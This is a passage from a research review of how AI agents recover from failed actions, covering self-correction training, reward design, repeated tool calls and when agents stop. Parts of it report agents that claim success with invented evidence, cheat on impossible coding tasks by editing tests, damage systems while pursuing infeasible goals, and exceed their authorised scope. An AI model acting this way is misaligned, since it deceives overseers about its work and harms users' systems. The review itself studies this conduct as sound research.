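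| Fine-tuning | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of correct answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The original model changed more than three times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Fine-tuning mostly taught it to leave its answers unchanged, and in the last row it no longer corrected any.

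Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed collection of old answers but worse at correcting the new ones it was producing, much as Wu and colleagues' models recognised injected errors but missed natural ones. The second is what they call behaviour collapse. A model can score well on both attempts by getting the first one right and repeating it, so ordinary RL may teach it to do that instead of revising.

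Their method, SCoRe, has two stages of RL. The first rewards the second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so that the model still makes mistakes it can practise correcting. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. After this training, the second answer was right 4.4 percentage points more often than the first. The original model's second answer was right 11.2 points less often than its first, so Kumar and colleagues report an improvement of 15.6 points.

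### ReTerm: returning to the scene of a failure

Unlike a wrong answer to a maths problem, a failed terminal run leaves behind edited files, half-installed software and running processes. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to continue from this state. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on terminal tasks inside virtual machines and saved the machine's complete state at the end of each failed run. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from the saved state. It was told that the run had failed but could not see the hidden tests, so it had to find out what was wrong.

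The team kept repairs that passed the tests and respected the task's constraints, but removed those in which the teacher repeated a failed action without learning anything new. This left about 10,000 examples, 6,000 for fine-tuning and 4,000 to supply tasks for RL. As in OS-RecoveryTrain, the student's context included the failed history, but the team trained the student only on the repair.

The RL stage builds on a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward R with those of the group:

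advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

ReTerm adds groups of attempts that start from a failure. When the agent fails a task, the software saves the machine's state, and the agent later makes 16 separate attempts to recover from that state. A queue supplies the newest failures first, so the agent practices on its recent mistakes. Each update used eight groups of ordinary attempts and two groups of recovery attempts.

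| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on repairs | 25.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| GRPO with recovery groups | 34.8% |

The advantage over standard GRPO is about six of the 89 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The agent trained with recovery groups also scored 6.7 to 12.4 points higher than the original model in three harnesses it had not trained in, so familiarity with one format is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

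The evidence on recovery itself is more modest. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' errors into five types and judge whether the agent had recovered, and people then checked the results. The agent trained with recovery groups did better than the original and the standard GRPO agent on every type. But it still recovered from at most 32% of errors of each type except wrongly used commands. One of the other four types is failing to notice a fault when testing the work. Recovery training gives little direct practice in this, because the agent reads at the start of the prompt that the previous attempt failed.

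Scores also rose on tests that don't use a terminal. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, accuracy went from 73.3% to 93.3%. The training must have improved more than the ability to repair a broken machine, so better recovery can't explain all of the Terminal-Bench gain.

### FC-SWE: what the record of the failure adds

Unlike the ReTerm agent, which inherits both the damage and the history, the agent in *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) receives only information about its failed attempt. When its fix for a software issue fails the tests, the system restores the code to its original state and starts a second attempt, showing the agent the failed fix and the test output.

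Each attempt is rewarded only for its own result, so a failure followed by a success scores 0 and 1. The team also tried giving both attempts the reward of the last one, which rewards the agent for a failed fix if the second attempt succeeds, just as an outcome reward credits the wrong subtraction in the pencil example. With this change, recovery on the second attempt fell from 20.4% to 17.7% in a single test run.

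The most informative comparison removes the failure record from training. The agent still gets a second attempt after each failure, but sees only the original issue. In the test, every agent sees its failed fix and the test output. The table gives results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three test runs:

| RL training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two attempts | First failures recovered |
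|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Standard GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Second attempts without the failure record | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Second attempts with the failure record | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

The comparison between the last two agents isolates the effect of a failure's content better than most experiments do, because both started from the same model and practised on the same tasks with the same number of attempts allowed. Only one was shown what had gone wrong, and it recovered from 19.0% of its first failures, compared with 12.6% for the other.

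The result still comes from one training run per method. The agent trained with standard GRPO was also never shown a failure record, yet it recovered from 15.7% of its failures. That is 3.1 points more than the other agent trained without the record, a difference almost as large as the 3.3 points between standard GRPO and the full method. Some of the drop to 12.6% may therefore have another cause, such as chance variation between training runs.

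Liufu and colleagues also compared a second attempt that used the failure record with a fresh one that did not:

| Agent | Recovered with the failure record | Recovered by starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Standard GRPO | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Trained with the failure record | 19.0% | 17.0% |

For the first two agents, seeing the failure made recovery less likely. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which errors in the history lead to more errors. Even the specially trained agent did worse with only its failed fix (15.7%) than with no record (17.0%). The record helped only when it included the test output. A developer who shows an agent its past failures without this kind of training could make the agent perform worse.

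The practical advantage is also smaller than the first table suggests. If the standard GRPO agent starts from scratch after failing, its rates imply that it solves about 50.3% of issues within two attempts, compared with 52.8% for the agent trained with the failure record. The two agents were already 2.8 points apart after the first attempt, so the second attempt did not widen the gap. Both agents also relied on the benchmark's own tests to determine when to try again, and such tests may not exist in ordinary use.

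### How the reward sets persistence

A developer can also change how long a model keeps trying without training it on examples of persistence. Yeo and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, and ran RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model's reasoning grew too long for the context window, and accuracy collapsed.

They replaced the simple reward with one that depends on length as well as correctness. If L is the length of the reasoning and M the maximum length, the reward is

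R = r_M + ½ (r₀ − r_M)(1 + cos(πL/M)),

where r₀ is the reward at zero length and r_M the reward as the length approaches the maximum. For correct answers, the reward falls from 2 to 1, which favours short solutions. For wrong answers, it rises from −10 to 0, so a model that is wrong loses less if it has worked for longer. Running into the limit without finishing costs 10.

These numbers determine how confident a model should be before it stops. Halfway to the limit, a correct answer earns 1.5 and a wrong one −5. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 5/6.5, or 77%. The same calculation at other lengths gives:

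| Share of the maximum length used | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | −10.00 | 83% |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

A model can expect to lose reward by guessing early unless it is fairly sure, but it loses nothing by guessing just before the limit. Yeo and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of trained risk aversion. The new reward stabilised both length and accuracy. When they instead made the reward for correct answers increase with length, the reasoning quickly became far longer.

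With enough training, the model began earning the reward for length by repeating itself on hard questions instead of working through them. It also made less use of the word "alternatively", which the team treated as a marker for a change of approach. Measured by length alone, the model would have looked more persistent, though it was exploring less. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced the problem.

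Another setting, the discount factor γ, controls how quickly a model gives up on an approach. RL often multiplies the reward for a token by γ for every token between it and the end. With γ = 0.99, a good idea 500 tokens before the answer gets less than 1% of the reward. Models trained this way changed approach more often and abandoned any that did not produce results quickly. They scored 47.9% on a set of 500 MATH problems, down from 50.4% before RL, whereas the best model trained without discounting the reward for correctness scored 58.0%.

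So an agent may retry too much or give up too soon because of the reward, even when its training text contains many examples of recovery from failure. Anyone who attributes an agent's poor persistence to its pretraining corpus must first rule out the reward as the cause.

### Whether RL creates recovery or draws it out

RL changes how models respond to failure, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them a new ability or makes them use one they already had from pretraining. If the second view is right, a pretraining corpus with few examples of recovery from failure could limit what RL can achieve.

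The best evidence for a new ability comes from problems that the starting model can't solve. Setlur and colleagues report that RL with progress rewards solved hard problems that the fine-tuned starting model failed even with a very large number of attempts. In *FC-SWE*, the failure record hurt the agent before the special training but helped it afterwards. SCoRe similarly turned a loss on the second attempt into a gain, which fine-tuning on the model's corrections had not done to any useful extent.

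Yeo and colleagues take the opposite view. They ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without fine-tuning it first, and counted five words associated with reflection: "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but most of the words became no more common, and the model had already used "recheck" before RL. Based on these results and the corrections they had found in web forums, they suggest that RL mainly recombines skills from pretraining. They acknowledge that the model may have been too small, or too used to short solutions, to develop longer reasoning. Counting five words would also miss most corrections the model makes without announcing them.

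Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiment also supports this view, since Llama gained much more from RL once a little fine-tuning had taught it to backtrack. The effect of extra attempts on the *FC-SWE* agents supports it too. At the first attempt, the agent trained with the failure record led the original model by 13.8 points. After up to eleven attempts each, the lead had narrowed to 9.6 points, with the trained agent solving 70.7% of the issues and the original model 61.1%. The original model could evidently solve many of the same issues, but less reliably.

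If a model solves problems after RL that it never solved before, however often it was sampled, this is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems. Suppose a task requires 20 decisions in a row, and a model makes each one correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so it would appear unable to do the task at all. If RL raises the rate for each decision to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time, though it could already make each decision some of the time before RL. Recovery may work like this, because it combines noticing an error, finding the cause, undoing the damage and trying something else.

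Part of the improvement may come from better first answers rather than from recovery. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that after reasoning models first reach an answer, their further reflection mostly confirms it. Fine-tuning on data with more of this reflection made the first answer more accurate but did not make models better at correcting wrong ones. A rise in accuracy after RL is therefore poor evidence for either side unless someone measures corrections separately, as Kumar and colleagues did.

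RL may not be necessary. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on long reasoning traces from the number puzzle Countdown. Qwen3-14B improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on a programming benchmark, although the traces contained neither competition maths nor code. Training on short solutions to varied maths problems, with the reasoning removed, raised the scores to only 17.0% and 40.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that habits such as backtracking transferred.

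The benefit depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B, which was initially much weaker, barely improved on the maths, and the weaker Qwen3 models tended to copy the length of the traces without the useful habits. The benefit also depended on the amount of training. Early in fine-tuning on maths traces, the models wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches, but later their answers became shorter and more accurate. A team that stopped training early could easily conclude that such traces teach a model to persist but not to recover.

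Ren and colleagues' results still fit the view that pretraining supplies the skill, because the models that were already strongest gained the most. To separate the explanations, researchers could pretrain two copies of a small model on the same problems, with corrections in only one copy's text, and then give both the same RL. If the copy without corrections caught up, that would show that RL can teach recovery by itself. If it stayed behind however long the RL lasted, the lack of corrections in pretraining would have set a limit that RL could not remove.

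## What agents do after an action fails

Most of the experiments described so far changed a model's training and then counted its successes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond to failure step by step, using 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ran in three harnesses and solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the harness. Current agents fail less often, and perhaps in different ways.

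### Where failed runs go wrong

In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the team marked the *decisive error*, which determined the outcome, and *lock-in*, the point after which the agent never recovered. They also marked the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full run.

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked into it by about step 12. The first visible sign of the error typically came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work.

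The team attributes 57.9% of decisive errors to agents misusing information they had or could easily have checked, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. This fits the earlier finding that student models learn more from teachers that inspect files before changing them.

Lock-in is identified in hindsight as the point after which an agent never recovered, though recovery may still have been possible. The agents could hardly have known that they had reached it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the runs step by step without knowing how they ended, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

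### How successful runs differ

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, so errors alone do not separate good runs from bad ones. Newer models also depend on recovery. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated robot arm in tasks designed to make the obvious approach fail. GPT-6 Astra repaired at least one error in 87% of its first-attempt successes, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 68% of its own.

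In the terminal runs, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

Both differences partly follow from the definitions. A successful recovery ends when it works, whereas a failed one can continue until the agent stops. The team also counted only responses before lock-in, and in many failed runs the first sign came after lock-in. Task difficulty may matter too. Zhao and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 coding runs, in which the link between long runs and failure reversed after they controlled for difficulty.

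Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent spends trying to recover. The limit would have to be generous, because half of the successful recoveries took 5 steps or more.

### What agents do when they do not recover

The team sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
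|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Excessive persistence was much more common than early quitting. The figures may understate how often agents persisted too long, because the team excluded runs that timed out. After lock-in, agents used 68% of their steps to repair the wrong problem or repeat the same approach.

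The useless checks often relied on the same false assumption as the original error. One agent had to create a shared folder in a system directory. When it learned that the `sudo` command was missing, it concluded that it lacked permission, created the folder elsewhere and carefully verified the access rights there. Checking access rights was reasonable, but the agent checked them on the wrong folder. None of the usual explanations (missing training data, copying from the context, the harness or the reward) accounts for this behaviour well on its own.

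### Repeating a failed call

After a failed tool call, the error message gives the model a reason to try something else. But the harness also adds the failed call to the model's context, and language models tend to copy text that is already in their context.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the two effects separately in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test was a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and writing files. For each failed call, Gumaan compared the model's probability of writing it before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the failure. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The exact failed call became the model's most likely output on 19% of the test items, up from 0% before the failure.

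To separate copying from the meaning of the error, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." If P is the probability of writing the failed call, then

log P(after the failure) − log P(before) = copying + meaning.

*Copying* is the change from adding the call with the neutral reply, and *meaning* is the further change from replacing that reply with the error. Together they averaged 17.4 in natural logarithms, and copying accounted for 14.5 of that, or 83%. If the models had used the error to avoid the call, the meaning term would have been negative. In a second test on repairing short programs, the meaning term was slightly negative, but copying far outweighed it.

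Several variations support this explanation. Repetition became more likely when the error message quoted the failed call or when the same call failed a second time. Making the error message more detailed made no clear difference. Replacing the call and its error with a bare note that attempt 1 had failed removed most of the effect.

Copying from the context is therefore the best explanation of word-for-word repetition in small models. It is less clear how much copying explains in large models, because the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family and Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters. In the K2 Team's much larger model, reworded attempts to interrupt a program outlasted exact copying and nearly disappeared only with fine-tuning, so training data better explains why a model repeats an approach in new words.

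### Repeating errors without repeating the words

A model can also continue a pattern of mistakes without copying any particular one, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their dictionary sums. They looked for the same effect in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that failures resembling it make up about 20% of those on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household game). These estimates are loose because the categories they searched include overlong plans and blaming the wrong cause, which can have many other origins.

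Asking models to recheck their running total each turn gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then filled their context windows. Showing a Gemma 3 model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is an option only for tasks that don't depend on older information.

Qwen3's reasoning models did not self-condition on the sums. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also found that reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. But on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often.

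### Whether to clear the record before a retry

If a failed attempt makes the next one worse, a harness could delete it and start again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues for this with a simple model. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and every later attempt, made with the failure still in the context, succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

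1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang applies this formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent and each had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula gives the observed 81.2% if the chance of success on each retry, p₁, is only 11.3%. Yang attributes this low rate to contamination by the failed attempts.

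Differences in difficulty between issues could explain Verdent's result equally well. An agent that always solves 69.3% of the issues, solves another 13.6% half the time and never solves the rest would score 76.1% and 81.2% without any contamination. Yang acknowledges this explanation for two other agents, which retried from a clean start and also improved much less than they would have if their attempts were independent.

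Gumaan tested clean restarts directly, along with other ways for a harness to handle failures. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 office tasks under each arrangement:

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Share of failed calls that were exact repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
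| Deleted the call and the error | 33% | 80% |
| Kept both and blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure made repetition much worse because the model always chose its most likely output, so the same text produced the same call. With some randomness, a fresh start could have produced something different, as it did in *FC-SWE*, where untrained agents recovered more often from a fresh start than after seeing their failure.

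Blocking exact repeats of a failed call reduced repetition, but the agent didn't solve more tasks. In one run, the model responded to the block by adding pieces of the error message to the same faulty call. The harness can stop an agent from repeating a call, but the agent still needs an idea of what to try instead.

### When the history helps

The LEAF experiments point the other way from Yang's argument. Each task contains a hidden trap. In one, a key turns only counterclockwise, and in another a card lies too flat for the gripper to pick up from above, so the agent has to slide it to an edge first. Agents had up to three attempts. In one condition they kept the whole history of earlier attempts, and in the other a fresh agent made each retry:

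| Agent | First attempt | Three attempts, fresh agents | Three attempts, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

The benefit was smaller for weaker agents, at 12.7 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On tasks with a single trap, 20% of the paired runs succeeded only with the history, and 1% succeeded only without it.

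Gumaan's models were far smaller than these agents, and the tasks were different. Xie and colleagues designed their tasks so that the obvious approach always fails, which makes the record of a failure unusually valuable. The record is therefore worth keeping only if the model can learn enough from it to outweigh the model's tendency to repeat the failure. Training can shift that balance, as it did in *FC-SWE*.

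### Repairing the wrong problem

An agent may notice a failure and try new things but repair the wrong problem because it has misunderstood the cause. This was the main obstacle for the strongest agents in LEAF. Xie and colleagues took failed attempts at traps involving hidden shapes or physical properties and gave fresh agents different amounts of information about them. When told only that the attempt had failed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 43%. Telling them the hidden cause raised their success rates to 71% and 93%, so they could usually make the repair once they knew what was wrong.

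In 51% of the attempts where GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they attributed the failure to a clumsy movement and adjusted the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the odd behaviour as a normal part of the scene. One task required putting cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Opus 5.5 noticed that the arm kept stopping early, concluded that the arm had reached the bottom of the box, and left the cubes on the lid.

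Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably fix a wrong diagnosis. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined the full reasoning of open models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. The models usually formed a wrong belief in the first steps and defended it in later ones. Invented observations were more common in longer reasoning, rising from 58% in the shortest quarter to 85% in the longest, though harder puzzles may have caused both the length and the inventions. *FoE* inserted a prompt that pointed out an early error, and the models often changed only the wording before continuing with the same logic.

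Copying probably doesn't explain the misdiagnoses in LEAF, since fresh agents made them too. The harness matters mainly through the instructions it adds. Switching between Codex, Claude Code and another agent harness changed success within three attempts by less than one percentage point for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and by about five for Sonnet 5.5. With GPT-6.1-Sol, success rose from 75.0% to 90.0% after the team added instructions to test physical assumptions with small, reversible actions, recheck finished steps, and change at least one important choice on each retry. First-attempt success rose by only 5 points.

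The most plausible underlying cause is a lack of training examples, because published text seldom shows people gathering evidence about their own failures. Training on verified repairs in OS-RecoveryTrain improved recovery, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that a model recovered better from misleading starts after it practised continuing from partial wrong solutions. But neither result separates the effect of better diagnosis from other possible reasons for the improvement.

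Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned four robot-control models only on successful runs. None solved more than 16.1% of new task instances on the first attempt or more than 22.6% within three attempts. A modest set of successes was therefore not enough for the models to solve most new instances, but the result doesn't show that adding failures would have helped, because no version was trained on both.

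### Finding a backup plan

Sometimes an action fails because a tool has stopped working, even though the agent made no mistake. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 database questions that they could answer with functions from a library of 4,450. Each question had at least two solutions using different functions. When an agent called a function that would have worked, the software could disable that function and reply that it was unavailable and the agent should try another.

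| Model | Accuracy without disabled functions | Accuracy with disabled functions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Larger models were more accurate overall but lost accuracy too. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model.

The difficulty of the search explains the drop better than copying, reward or missing examples of recovery. With a function disabled, even a perfectly flexible agent has to find two solutions in a huge library instead of one, so the drop does not show that the agents stuck to their first plan. In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the prompt listed only the three functions needed for the two solutions, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy.

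Wang and colleagues also made some questions impossible by leaving only irrelevant functions available. Llama 3.3 often gave up before the turn limit, while Qwen2.5 usually kept trying. Both used the same harness, so the difference must come from the models, probably from their training. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the training data from those of the reward.

### Carrying an error into the next task

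Some agents store lessons from earlier tasks and consult them later. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for a way a wrong lesson could return after it is deleted. The agent follows the lesson and stores the resulting run. When it later draws lessons from its stored runs, it arrives at the same wrong one again.

One study compared four kinds of memory over ten rounds of practice, with three models on three sets of tasks. On average, agents that stored complete runs solved 53.5% of new tasks, those that stored only lessons solved 49.0%, and those that stored both solved 49.3%. The best design solved 59.9%. It kept complete runs, wrote advice for each task when this seemed useful, and then discarded the advice. A basic agent without memory averaged about 41%.

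A more direct test compared discarding the advice with storing it for later tasks. Storing it reduced Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

The models' weights stayed fixed, so the design of the memory, which is part of the harness, best explains these differences. The evidence that agents reproduce errors is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that suspect lessons tended to follow earlier suspect lessons, but difficult tasks could have produced both the earlier and later ones. An agent can also repeat errors from stored runs, even if it discards every lesson.

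### Switching too early

The opposite of excessive persistence is *underthinking*, in which a model drops a promising approach before working it through. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhou and colleagues of cases in which further reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of these cases, the model expressed doubt and then abandoned its approach. In NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the word "alternatively" was more than four times as common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

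The word count is weak evidence that switching causes errors, because hard questions lead to more wrong answers and also give a model more reason to look for alternatives. The cases in which a correct answer became wrong are stronger evidence, since the model had already found the solution.

Reward is the best-supported explanation for switching too early, because models switched more often when Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward. Training data could also contribute, since reasoning traces often include another approach after the correct answer, but its effect has not been separated from that of the reward.

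All of these results come from written reasoning about problems with a single answer. Zhao and colleagues' categories for terminal runs do not include abandoning a sound approach, so their figures do not show how often agents do this.

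## When agents stop, report failure or ask for help

An agent misjudges what more work will achieve when it drops a sound approach or keeps repairing the wrong problem. It usually can't know whether a task is solvable, but each failed attempt makes that less likely. At some point the agent should stop or hand the task to a person.

### When another try is worth its cost

In an invented example, 70% of the tasks an agent receives are solvable, and each try at a solvable task succeeds 30% of the time. A solution is worth 1 and a try costs 0.05. After n failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is

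0.3 × (0.7 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.7 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.3).

The fraction is the probability that the task is solvable, given the failures so far. Another try is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 5%:

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next try succeeds | Try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 21% | Yes |
| 3 | 44% | 13.3% | Yes |
| 5 | 28% | 8.5% | Yes |
| 6 | 22% | 6.5% | Yes |
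| 7 | 16% | 4.8% | No |

An agent is right to stop after seven failures, even though about one in six of the tasks it abandons at that point is solvable. An agent that follows this rule gains 0.43 per task on average, while one that continues until it succeeds or reaches 50 tries loses 0.17 per task, because it loses 2.5 on every unsolvable task.

Suppose the agent has to learn these chances from a record of other people's work. If the record contains only tasks that somebody eventually solved, the next try succeeds 30% of the time after any number of failures, so an agent that relies on it will never stop. A record of only first-try successes provides no information about retrying.

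The first of these records could contain many failures and repairs, since it lacks only the tasks that people were right to abandon. Fine-tuning an agent only on successful runs creates this kind of record, as would adding only repaired failures to a corpus. Real models learn from far more than one record, so this example illustrates how missing failures could cause excessive persistence but isn't evidence that they do.

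An agent should stop trying sooner if it can ask for help. If handing the task to a person is worth 0.5 on average, a successful try gains only 0.5 more than asking would. Another try then needs a 10% chance of success to be worth making, so the agent should ask after five failures.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out a rule of this kind for a weaker model that can pass a task to a stronger one. The weaker model updates its estimate of its chance of success as it works. The method depends on these estimates being calibrated, so that the model succeeds on about 20% of the tasks to which it gives a 20% chance. The paper confirms this in simulations but leaves open whether current models' uncertainty signals are calibrated well enough.

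### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks directly test whether agents stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, two such integers are divisible by 3 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects three. A correct function fails this test, so an agent that passes must have cheated, for example by editing the test or writing a special case for it.

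The team told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of GitHub issues when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the issues with contradictory tests. On shorter programming problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Agents that kept trying honestly until they ran out of submissions did not count as cheating, so a low rate does not prove that an agent knows when to stop.

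In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks, a third of which had contradictory or infeasible goals. The agents could declare failure at any step, but they blindly pursued these goals in 87.4% of cases on average, as classified by a language-model judge. The rates ranged from 70.0% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The team refined the tasks until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates do not show how common it is in ordinary use.

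One impossible task asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is disk space the operating system uses as extra memory. After failing in the graphical interface, agents tried terminal commands, which sometimes damaged the partition table so badly that the machine would no longer start. On a solvable task, changing the method after a failure would count as good recovery. Training agents to recover better could therefore make them more harmful on impossible tasks, unless they also learn when to stop.

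Newer models do better on similar tests. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists how often two models exploited a loophole when the task was impossible:

| Model | Coding | Coding, with a warning against exploits | Graphical interface | Graphical interface, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
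| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The summary also lists retrying failed actions hundreds of times among the newer model's faults.

OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they are authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable across settings. The test measures only whether models exceed their authorisation, so an agent that retried endlessly within its limits would get a perfect score.

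### Questions that should go unanswered

When a question has no answer, a model can stop by abstaining, which means declining to give a definite reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets of questions that were underspecified, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which the reasoning models had specifically trained on.

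This is a problem for any plan to improve persistence by adding reasoning traces. Such traces normally end with an answer, like the record of solved tasks in the example. That could explain why models trained on them abstain less. The rewards used to train reasoning models could also explain it, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable, even though they represent internally whether it can be solved. Ye and colleagues found the same gap between internal representation and output with errors in word problems.

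Abstaining more often does not always improve a model's results. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was almost the same.

### Asking for missing information

Agents can't complete some tasks until someone supplies a missing fact. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five such gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of race results without saying how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask questions of a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable person. If a question is about one of the gaps, the tool supplies the missing fact. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

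The team scores the questions by precision, the share that concerned a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved. It combines these into

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

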